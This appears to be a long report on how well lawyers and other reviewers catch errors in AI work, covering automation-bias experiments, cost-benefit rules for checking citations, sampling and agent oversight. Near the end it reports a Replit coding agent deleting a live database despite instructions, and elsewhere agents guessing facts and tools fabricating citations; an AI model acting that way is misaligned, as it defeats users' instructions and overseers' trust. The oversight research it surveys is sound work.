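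A firm can check whether a tool has changed without evaluating it from scratch. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose giving a model a short test of 40 questions, estimating its skill from the answers, and comparing the estimate with an earlier one. A more sensitive method compares the new answers with the old ones question by question. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers first measured how often each model did this, then looked for differences beyond that rate. Their questions came from safety benchmarks, but a law firm could do much the same with a few dozen research questions whose answers its lawyers have confirmed. Comparing individual answers matters because a tool can improve on contracts and get worse on tax while its total score stays the same.

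Such a test should include questions where the right answer is a list of controlling cases, because a record of correct citations doesn't show whether the tool left any cases out. The record also includes only the errors that somebody noticed. If reviewers catch half of a tool's mistakes, a tool that is wrong 10% of the time will have a recorded error rate of 5%, and supervisors who check less carefully will see an even lower rate.

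## How well people catch errors in AI work

A review's *detection rate* is the share of errors it catches. A law partner who knew this rate could estimate how many mistakes remain in a brief after a two-hour review, but hardly anyone in legal practice has measured it. Most of the good experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a reader's answer with a confirmed diagnosis.

### Looking, recognizing and correcting

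To stop an error, a reviewer needs a reason to check the work, the ability to recognize the error, and the power to get it corrected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the last two in a general framework for human oversight, in which overseers must understand enough to see when they should act and have enough control to do so. The court cases show why a reason to check matters too. In *Wadsworth*, Morgan could have spotted an invented case and had the authority to stop the motion, but he saw no reason to check Ayala's work.

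A weakness at any of these steps limits the whole review. In an invented example, a reviewer looks up half the citations in a brief, recognizes 80% of the errors among them, and gets 90% of those fixed before filing. The review then removes 36% of the errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). Training that made the reviewer perfect at recognizing errors would raise this to only 45%, while looking up every citation would double it to 72%. Firms that respond to a bad filing with a training course are often working on the wrong step.

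People also catch some types of error more easily than others. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries of real cases harder to detect than obvious citation errors. For example, when asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity, a research tool might describe the courts as split and cite a real case that does not support the tool's claim.

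### What counts as automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that researchers first described it in aviation. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, suggested that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they already have.

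Wrong advice from an AI may mislead a reviewer into missing an error, or the reviewer may be careless and would have missed it whoever wrote the draft. An experiment can separate the two by comparing how people do on the same cases alone and with wrong advice. Careless people do badly both times, so if people do worse with the advice, it has misled them.

Even that result does not prove bias. Someone who sensibly relies on a tool that is right 95% of the time will also do worse on the other 5%, and may still make fewer mistakes overall. Researchers need to show that people ignored evidence they had, or relied on the tool more than its record justified, before calling it bias.

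People also defer to other people. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A partner who defers to a confident associate may be making much the same mistake.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category of cancer risk. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

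A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and with a false AI finding |
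|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it fully protected readers only in the second, where each percentage is based on just 30 readings. The mammogram figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% includes any help the right advice gave and overstates the harm from the wrong advice. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

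An AI system can also mislead by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI system had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They apparently took the lack of a prompt as reassurance. A law firm partner could similarly miss a controlling case that an AI system omitted from a list of authorities, because the list looks complete, although nobody seems to have tested this.

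In a 2025 randomized trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to critically evaluate its output. They could consult or ignore written recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

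The physicians who received the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, plus or minus about six. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss averaged about 28 points per flawed case. Training did not prevent this harm, but because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether training reduced it.

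This trial also compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. Incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy well below that baseline. The article also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

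### Lawyers and law students

No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors lawyers or law students catch in AI-written text, though the available legal studies measure related things.

In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong, describes training students to use generative AI responsibly and then examining 28 of their assignments. Wholly invented sources were rare, but several students cited real sources for claims that did not appear in them. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The figure in the source applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

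Alimardani himself missed several such errors at first, and found them only when he spent hours on each assignment checking every claim against its source. He thinks the students began cautiously and came to trust the polished text, which he calls "verification drift". That is plausible, but some students may never have checked. The study had no comparison group and covered only the 28 of 72 students who agreed to take part.

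Finding fabricated citations may make people check AI work more. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had found fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never found one. The difference could also arise because students who check more will find more fabrications.

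In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer fully or correctly. The study tested comprehension rather than error-catching, but it suggests that readers cannot make up for what a summary omits.

In a randomized trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), law students completed legal tasks with AI tools. Students who used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering, handed in no more hallucinations than students without AI. This is encouraging for the quality of the finished work, but it doesn't show what share of the tool's errors the students caught, because the tool may have made few.

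### A court with four minutes per case

The most useful legal evidence comes from debt collection in Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt never responds, the company that sued can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 such requests a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

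Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim brought too late, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The court rejected none of the 92 cases they sampled at the request stage, although six had a defect of the most serious kind. No AI was involved, so human reviewers were already missing serious errors in human work.

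The researchers then built an assistant that indicates whether each requirement is met and shows the passages it relied on. They tested it in a simulation with 66 law students, with half of the review done with the assistant and half without. Everyone had 80 minutes of training, a checklist, and up to ten minutes per case. The researchers planted none of the errors in the assistant's recommendations.

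Students with the assistant were right about 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided students on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, so students could have gained just by agreeing with it. Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, but only by one to three points, which could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

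The gains were uneven for the errors that matter most. When the requested amount did not match the original complaint, students caught 94% of defective cases with the assistant and 61% without it. For problems with the debtor's address, they caught slightly fewer with the assistant (63%) than without it (68%). Each comparison is based on fewer than 20 defective cases.

Even without AI, the students rejected eight of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, while the court had rejected none of its six. The cases differed, and the students were more willing to reject in general, since they also rejected 18% of the cases that were sound on those points. Still, a checklist and a few extra minutes may have helped at least as much as the AI system did. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court, which would show whether busy staff get the same benefit.

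### Reviewing the work of an agent

An AI agent that carries out a long task on a computer leaves much more to review than a recommendation with a quotation beside it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its steps, explanations and screenshots.

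In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

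The researchers next tried three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so the ranking is tentative. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have done worst because it makes a process look orderly.

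In the third study, the researchers combined the best features into a new display and compared it with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, but a display can make review feel easier without making it better.

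Omissions were a problem here too. One participant said it was possible to check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans or tumors in X-rays, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target.

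A simple model shows how much the second habit can matter. Suppose each citation gives a reader some impression of being wrong, on a scale where sound citations average 0 and fabricated ones average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reader flags everything above a cutoff. If a share *p* of citations is fabricated, the reader makes the fewest mistakes in total with:

cutoff = 1.5 + ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / 3

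The reader catches 93% of fabricated citations when half of all citations are fabricated, but only 58% when 2% are. The reader's skill stays the same while the cutoff rises from 1.5 to 2.8.

That higher cutoff makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. For a lawyer, a false alarm takes a few minutes to check in a database, while a miss can lead to a sanction. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the best cutoff goes back to 1.5, even with 2% fabricated. The reader would then look up two or three sound citations in a forty-citation brief, which seems worth the time. But reviewers may drift toward the higher cutoff out of habit, because nearly everything they check turns out to be fine.

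Researchers don't know whether the effect carries over to reading. Research on prevalence and AI has looked at images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, studied how radiologists respond to a test set in which half the mammograms show cancer. No comparable study of briefs or citations seems to exist. The effect probably applies to a partner who skims a draft for anything odd, since the partner is searching for rare targets using weak clues.

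The rarity of errors should matter much less once the partner looks a citation up, because a database search separates real cases from invented ones far better than an impression does. If the averages in the model are 6 apart instead of 3, making errors rare lowers the catch rate only from 99.9% to 99%. Rarity is therefore most harmful when it leads reviewers to stop looking things up.

Errors were common in these experiments. The advice was wrong in 30% of the cases in the main mammogram test and in half of the cases for one group in the physicians' trial. The agent's answers in the final study were wrong half the time. If reading follows the same pattern as visual search, reviewers of a good AI system will catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did, though there will be fewer errors to catch.

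### Which remedies have measured effects

The evidence best supports showing reviewers the source. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 206 law students received legal complaints with AI highlighting, AI summaries, or no AI help. Highlighting cut the time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. The difference may be because highlighting keeps the reader in the original document. The Los Angeles assistant also displayed its sources, but that experiment had no version without them, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the quotations.

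Sources help reviewers catch errors only if they open them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. This is especially risky in law, where the AI system may have invented the citation itself.

The evidence that explanations help people catch AI errors is weaker than it first appears. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers concluded that explanations help physicians identify errors.

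Their other figures suggest a different cause. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) and with the basic output (30.6%). The step-by-step advice was also right more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The reasoning may have persuaded radiologists to accept good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice. Radiologists did much worse with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

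A reviewer can also form an independent judgment before seeing the AI output. The argument for this is strong because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its answer before forming their own. However, none of the experiments described here tested this remedy. Doing all the research twice would defeat the purpose of delegating it, but a partner could spend five minutes listing the cases and arguments a draft should contain before opening it. The list would also help the partner notice omissions.

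Airport security software commonly tests screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. A law firm could similarly insert fake citations into drafts and count how many its reviewers catch, provided it removes the rest before filing. This would make errors less rare and give reviewers a reason to look. It would also give the firm a rough detection rate. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. No one has tested whether planting errors makes lawyers better at finding real ones.

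Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, but report no measured effect. Rotation could also lose useful knowledge, because each new reviewer has to learn the weaknesses the previous one had noticed.

### Whether human review is mostly nominal

Mitchell and colleagues argue that much human review of AI agents is nominal. An agent produces more material than its user can read and keeps asking for approval, until the user stops paying attention to what they are approving. Meanwhile, the user gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes less able to judge it.

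Some evidence suggests that people miss errors in AI work and that using AI can weaken their own skills. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, all of which had got past the person responsible for the filing. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

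But human review with AI can work well, even when the targets are rare. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers. Their screen-reading workload was also 44% lower. Clinicians can also overrule a machine. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, they accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in only a quarter of cases.

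Sánchez suggests that review works when checking is much easier than doing the task. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a complex diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores (76% with it and 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently could not tell when to take its advice. Sánchez's explanation is untested, but it fits the Los Angeles results, where accuracy improved most clearly on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact.

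Some errors in legal work are much easier to catch than others. Confirming that a case exists is quick and needs little judgment, so a reviewer with database access, enough time and the authority to hold back a filing should catch nearly every invented case. Judging whether a brief leaves out a better argument requires knowing the law about as well as its author should, and a partner who only reads the draft may approve it without checking for one.

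## How much to check, and where

A partner with two hours and forty citations has to choose between checks, because reading every case and also searching for missing arguments would take days. A simple rule is to make a check when:

*C* < *p* × *d* × *H*

*C* is the partner's time spent on the check, in minutes. *p* is the chance the item is wrong, and *d* is the detection rate of this check. *H* is the harm avoided by catching the error, which is the harm it would do if it got out minus what it takes to fix.

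Suppose a database lookup takes one minute and catches 98% of fabricated citations. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an error takes ten hours to deal with if it escapes and ten minutes if it is caught in time, so catching it saves 590 minutes (*H*). At a fabrication rate of 1.23%, the lowest that Liu and colleagues measured, each one-minute lookup saves about seven minutes of later work on average (0.0123 × 0.98 × 590). The lookup takes more time than it saves only when the rate is below about 0.17%.

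AI changes *p* the most. Careful associates almost never invent a case, so looking up their citations only to confirm that the cases exist was nearly pointless. With an AI system, *p* depends on the model and version, which the partner may not know. A database lookup detects invented cases at the same rate whoever wrote the draft. *C* has gone up in one respect, because the quickest check on an associate is to ask whether they read the case, and that check failed completely when the lawyer in *Mata* tried it on ChatGPT. As for *H*, a client suffers the same harm whoever made the mistake, but invented citations also expose the lawyer to sanctions.

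For the strongest recent models, *p* may be low enough to change the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections of Thai law it cited, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.05%. At that rate, a lookup is worth about 0.3 minutes, so spending a minute on one would be worthwhile only if an escaped fabrication wasted more than about 35 hours. The rate for American case law is probably higher, and a lawyer barred from a court for two years loses far more than 35 hours. The lookup is therefore still worth a minute in a court filing, but perhaps not in an internal memo.

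### Forty citations

A fabrication rate that sounds tolerable for one citation is too high for a whole brief. If each of a brief's forty citations has the same independent chance *p* of being fabricated, the chance that at least one is fabricated is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. That chance is about 39% at a fabrication rate of 1.23%, and about 93% at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%.

However, errors may cluster rather than occur independently. If the same 1.23% average came entirely from one brief in ten, each of those briefs would contain about five fabrications. Clustering makes a random sample more useful because it is more likely to reveal a bad brief. The table gives the chance that a random sample misses every fabrication in a brief with forty citations.

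| Fabrications in the brief | Partner checks 10 | Partner checks 20 | Partner checks 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 41% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With three fabrications, the partner would have to check 25 citations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a single fabrication, it would take 38, which is nearly all of them. Finding one also leaves the others in place, so a sample only helps if a bad result leads to a full check. (Partners rarely sample at random anyway. Looking up only the most important citations protects the argument but leaves the minor ones untested.)

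Checking a sample is enough when a few remaining errors are tolerable and the purpose is to estimate the error rate or catch a badly flawed batch, as might be the case with a thousand AI summaries of routine contracts. Every item needs checking when a single error can do serious harm and each check is quick. This applies to confirming that the sources cited in a court filing exist, which would take the partner forty minutes at one minute per source.

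### Where to spend the rest of the time

The partner still has eighty minutes and would traditionally spend them on the hardest passages. This works well if the delegate makes mistakes where people find the work hard. AI systems' mistakes only partly follow that pattern, so difficulty is a weaker guide to *p* than it was with associates.

It is better to rank checks by the harm they prevent per minute, or *p* × *d* × *H* / *C*. The lookups above prevent about seven minutes of harm for each minute spent. Comparing a quotation with its source might take two minutes. With a 5% chance of an error, a 95% detection rate and 200 minutes of harm, it prevents nearly five minutes of harm per minute. Reworking the analysis of two conflicting precedents might take half an hour. With a 20% chance of an error, a 50% detection rate and 600 minutes of harm, it prevents two. These numbers are invented, and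 all three checks are worth making. But a partner who starts with the conflicting precedents may run out of time before reaching the quicker checks, which prevent more harm per minute.

Hard passages still deserve attention, because cases often depend on them and *H* is then large, but difficulty alone shouldn't decide the order of checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) similarly sorts tasks by how new they are and how far software can check the result. An agent writing a novel algorithm can correct many of its own mistakes if it has good tests, but a person still has to review a routine report that software can't test.

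Most checks also have diminishing returns. Lijo assumes that a reviewer who looks steadily finds a defect after five minutes on average, so *V* minutes of checking catch a share 1 − e^(−*V*/5) of defects. With the same costs as before, checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts are defective (5 / 590). Above that rate, the best checking time is 5 × ln(defect rate / 0.85%) minutes, which is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are defective and just under one minute when 1% are.

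As long as any checking is worthwhile, a reviewer who follows the formula lets a defect through in 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI system is, because the reviewer checks a better system less. Better AI then saves time without making the finished work more accurate. This result depends on the shape of the detection curve, and Lijo found that the share of missed defects does not stay constant with other shapes.

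Trusting a tool too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If a tool gets more than 8.5% of drafts wrong, a reviewer who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but the extra errors leave everyone 33 minutes worse off overall. A reviewer who thinks it ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about seven minutes. So a supervisor who is unsure about a tool should lean toward distrusting it.

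Reviewers may also check less than the rule recommends because someone else bears part of the harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a trade-off that even careful people make when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically that a fully rational worker can check less than is good for the employer, because the two weigh effort and failure differently. In their model, two workers with almost the same ability to spot errors can also behave very differently, with one doing the whole job by hand and the other delegating it to AI.

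### Why omissions are so expensive to find

Reading a draft catches few omissions, so *d* is close to zero, and a check that catches more may take as much work as the original research. Williams argues that the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. He cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore appellate decisions binding on the local court.

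Redoing the work may be the only way to be confident that nothing is missing, but a partial check takes less time. For example, the research might take five hours by hand, with a 10% chance that the AI system missed a controlling case and forty hours of extra work if it did and nobody caught it. If repeating the research finds the missing case 80% of the time, it saves an average of 192 minutes but takes 300, so it isn't worthwhile. Twenty minutes with a treatise and a list of later decisions that cite the main cases might find it 40% of the time, saving an average of 96 minutes. If missing the case would mean 200 hours of extra work, repeating the research is worthwhile even after the quick search.

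When full verification is too expensive, a lawyer can decline the task, do it without AI, or use AI only for the parts that someone can check. Williams adds that the lawyer can verify what is checkable and accept the remaining risk, though this may leave them liable. Most lawyers who file AI-assisted research presumably do this already, whether or not they have thought about it.

### The verification-value paradox

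Checking AI work thoroughly can take as long as doing the work by hand, and then AI may save no time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that this is often the case in legal practice.

Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in Auckland, argues that anything a language model produces could be false, because it reproduces patterns from its training data and has no built-in connection to the facts. Lawyers also can't see how it reached an answer, so they can't check its reasoning instead of the result. According to Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, which quotes the paper at length, Yuvaraj expects neither flaw to disappear soon and thinks automated checkers may share both.

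In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a short commentary, Yuvaraj argues that lawyers must verify AI output manually and thoroughly because they owe honesty to the court and are responsible for whatever they produce. A tool's net value is the time and money it saves minus the time and money spent checking its output. Yuvaraj argues that the savings and the checking rise together, since people who trust AI with more important work have more to lose from its mistakes and need to check it more carefully. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value is often negligible, but calls this a hypothesis and accepts that technology can be useful in some contexts.

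Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on a legal website, objects that Yuvaraj gives no measurements of time, though it gives none itself. It also argues that lawyers have always had to verify juniors' memos and other people's drafts, and that editing a mediocre draft is faster than writing from nothing, even with verification. The critique says Yuvaraj judges legal AI by general chatbots, relies on outdated studies and overestimates human accuracy. The complaint about chatbots is only partly fair, because Yuvaraj also relies on the error rates that Magesh and colleagues found in tools made for law firms.

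A lawyer with over thirty years' experience replied in the comments that establishing that a case does not exist can take a long time, and that lawyers also have to look for what AI has left out. The point about omissions is stronger, because with a full legal database, searching for an invented case should take about as long as searching for a real one, though a lawyer with poor database access may need much longer.

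In an example from Above the Law, AI does legal research that would take a lawyer ten hours and produces 25 citations. The lawyer then spends eight hours or more checking that the cases exist and support the argument. That is about 19 minutes per case, which is plausible for reading a decision. But a lawyer who did the research by hand would have read those cases too, as part of the ten hours, so only the checking beyond that is extra work from using AI. Slaw's critique claims that many litigators do not read the cases they cite. For them, most of the eight hours would be new work, although arguably they should have been doing it for their clients already.

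Some tasks take much less time to check than to do. An AI system that finds one sentence in a 900-page transcript may save a lawyer a day, and the lawyer can confirm the result in a minute. For professional work in general, Lijo uses figures from GDPval, a set of work tasks compiled by OpenAI. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI attempt. GPT-5, a model from 2025, made experts only 1.12 times as fast if they reviewed every draft and redid the unsatisfactory ones from scratch.

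That result is close to Yuvaraj's prediction, but the main reason for it was failed drafts rather than checking. Review took 27% of the time needed to do the task, and most of the other time spent went to redoing failed drafts. By the same calculation, experts would be 2.6 times as fast if nine drafts out of ten were good enough, and at most about 3.6 times as fast if none failed. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every bad draft, but they miss some.

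*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. In a later trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, AI tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports another trial, with about 100 students, in which AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%.

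These results count against the claim that checking usually cancels the savings, at least for tasks like the ones tested. But students in an experiment face no sanctions, and they may have checked less than a lawyer must before filing. Schwarcz acknowledges in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that reviewing and correcting AI work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers. He thinks newer evidence increasingly favors AI. But in a 2026 survey that Williams cites, 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working.

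Measuring only the time saved can also make an AI tool look worthwhile when it isn't. In an experiment that Lijo reanalyzed, management consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without GPT-4, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. The tool saved time overall only if a wrong answer would take less than about 47 minutes to fix.

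Yuvaraj's conclusion is therefore plausible for legal research in which a missing case could be decisive, but not for legal work in general. Its least convincing premise is that checking costs rise in step with savings. In Lijo's model, if the harm from an error stays the same and checking remains worthwhile, a tenfold fall in the error rate removes about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. However, newer models cite more cases per document and so give lawyers more to check, which supports Yuvaraj. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper from MIT Sloan, raises a similar concern about the whole economy, arguing that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge.

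### Policies in place of error rates

To apply the checking rule properly, a lawyer needs *p*, *d* and *H* for a particular tool and task. The ABA's Opinion 512 assumes that lawyers can at least estimate them. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, similarly divides risk into how often a tool fails, how severe the failure is, and how likely someone is to catch it. He finds that existing studies measure failure rates for a few tools at single points in time, and barely measure severity or the likelihood of detection. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

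Williams argues that legal institutions have filled the gap with procedure. Firms write policies requiring verification, and bar associations run training courses. Lawyers try a tool on a handful of documents and keep the results to themselves. New York's court system approves AI products for its staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. A guide for legal aid organizations tells them to define their own baselines for error rates, although these organizations have little money or expertise to do so. Opinion 512 suggests consulting people who know the tools, but those people have no better data. The lawyer's signature certifies that a review took place but doesn't guarantee its quality.

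This explains well why so much guidance on legal AI repeats the same advice, but it explains the sanctions cases less well. Williams uses *Withers* as an example of a policy that told lawyers to verify without telling them how much. The lawyer in that case did not verify the output at all, so better estimates of the error rate would hardly have helped. No one needs a precise rate before looking up citations either, because a lookup takes so little effort that it is worth doing whether the rate is 1% or 10%. Error rates matter more for checks that take more work, such as reading every cited case in full or repeating the research, which may be worth doing if the tool gets 20% of its answers wrong but not if it gets 2% wrong.

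### Why sampling works in document review

Lawyers do have good data on error rates for one kind of computer-assisted work. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and files and hand over the relevant ones. In *technology-assisted review*, software sorts the documents into relevant and irrelevant, and lawyers label samples by hand to measure how well it did. Courts have accepted the method for more than a decade.

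Suppose the software marks 100,000 out of a million documents as relevant. Lawyers read a random sample of those and find that 80% are relevant. The software's *precision*, the share of selected documents that are relevant, is therefore about 80%, which suggests about 80,000 correct selections. The lawyers also read 1,500 of the 900,000 rejected documents and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant, which suggests that the software missed about 9,000. Its *recall*, the share of relevant documents that it found, is therefore about 90% (80,000 / 89,000).

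Here sampling measures omissions as well as wrong selections, because the missed documents are all in the rejected pile. According to Williams, the method works because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample correctly at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, which a side can meet without finding every document.

A generated brief differs on all three points. It is unique, judging it properly may take as long as writing it, and the court will not accept even a small percentage of invented cases. Liu and colleagues estimated fabrication rates from thousands of citations in generated documents, so Williams goes a little too far in concluding that statistical methods do not apply to such documents. A fabrication rate can help a firm choose a tool or decide how much to check, but it can't show that a particular brief is free of fabrications.

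Document review is also where the verification-value paradox looks weakest. ComplexDiscovery's *we wanted smarter legal tech but instead got an expensive dependency* reports prices of $0.11 to $0.50 per document for AI review, down from $1.50 to $3.00 for human review about two years earlier. For a million documents, that is at most $500,000 instead of at least $1.5 million. Human review of a 3,000-document sample at $3 each would add only $9,000. The cost of checking stays small because ten million documents require hardly any larger a sample than one million. The same approach could probably work for other repetitive tasks, such as extracting renewal dates from thousands of similar leases, if the client can tolerate a known error rate.

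### When to take over from an agent

Checking an AI agent's finished work can be too late if the agent has been acting along the way. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, with fewer approvals once an agent has shown it is reliable. Under the checking rule, an irreversible action has a very high *H*, so it needs approval even when the agent has a good record. Showing that an agent is reliable also takes many checks. Lijo calculates that a supervisor who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective needs to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects.

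A supervisor can also use the agent's recent behavior to decide when to check. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model errors that lead to further errors, as when an agent misreads a test result and then edits the wrong file. Each incident raises the expected rate of new incidents, and the increase fades with time. For example, an agent might normally have 0.1 incidents per hour, and each incident might add 0.5 to that rate, an increase that halves every hour. The rate is 0.6 per hour just after an incident, but about 0.16 after three hours without another. A supervisor should therefore watch closely after an error and can gradually relax if nothing else goes wrong.

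Yan and colleagues found some evidence for this pattern in real agents. In records of coding sessions and of agents working under conflicting goals, predictions of later incidents were better when they took earlier ones into account. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and the coding test included only 52 incidents.

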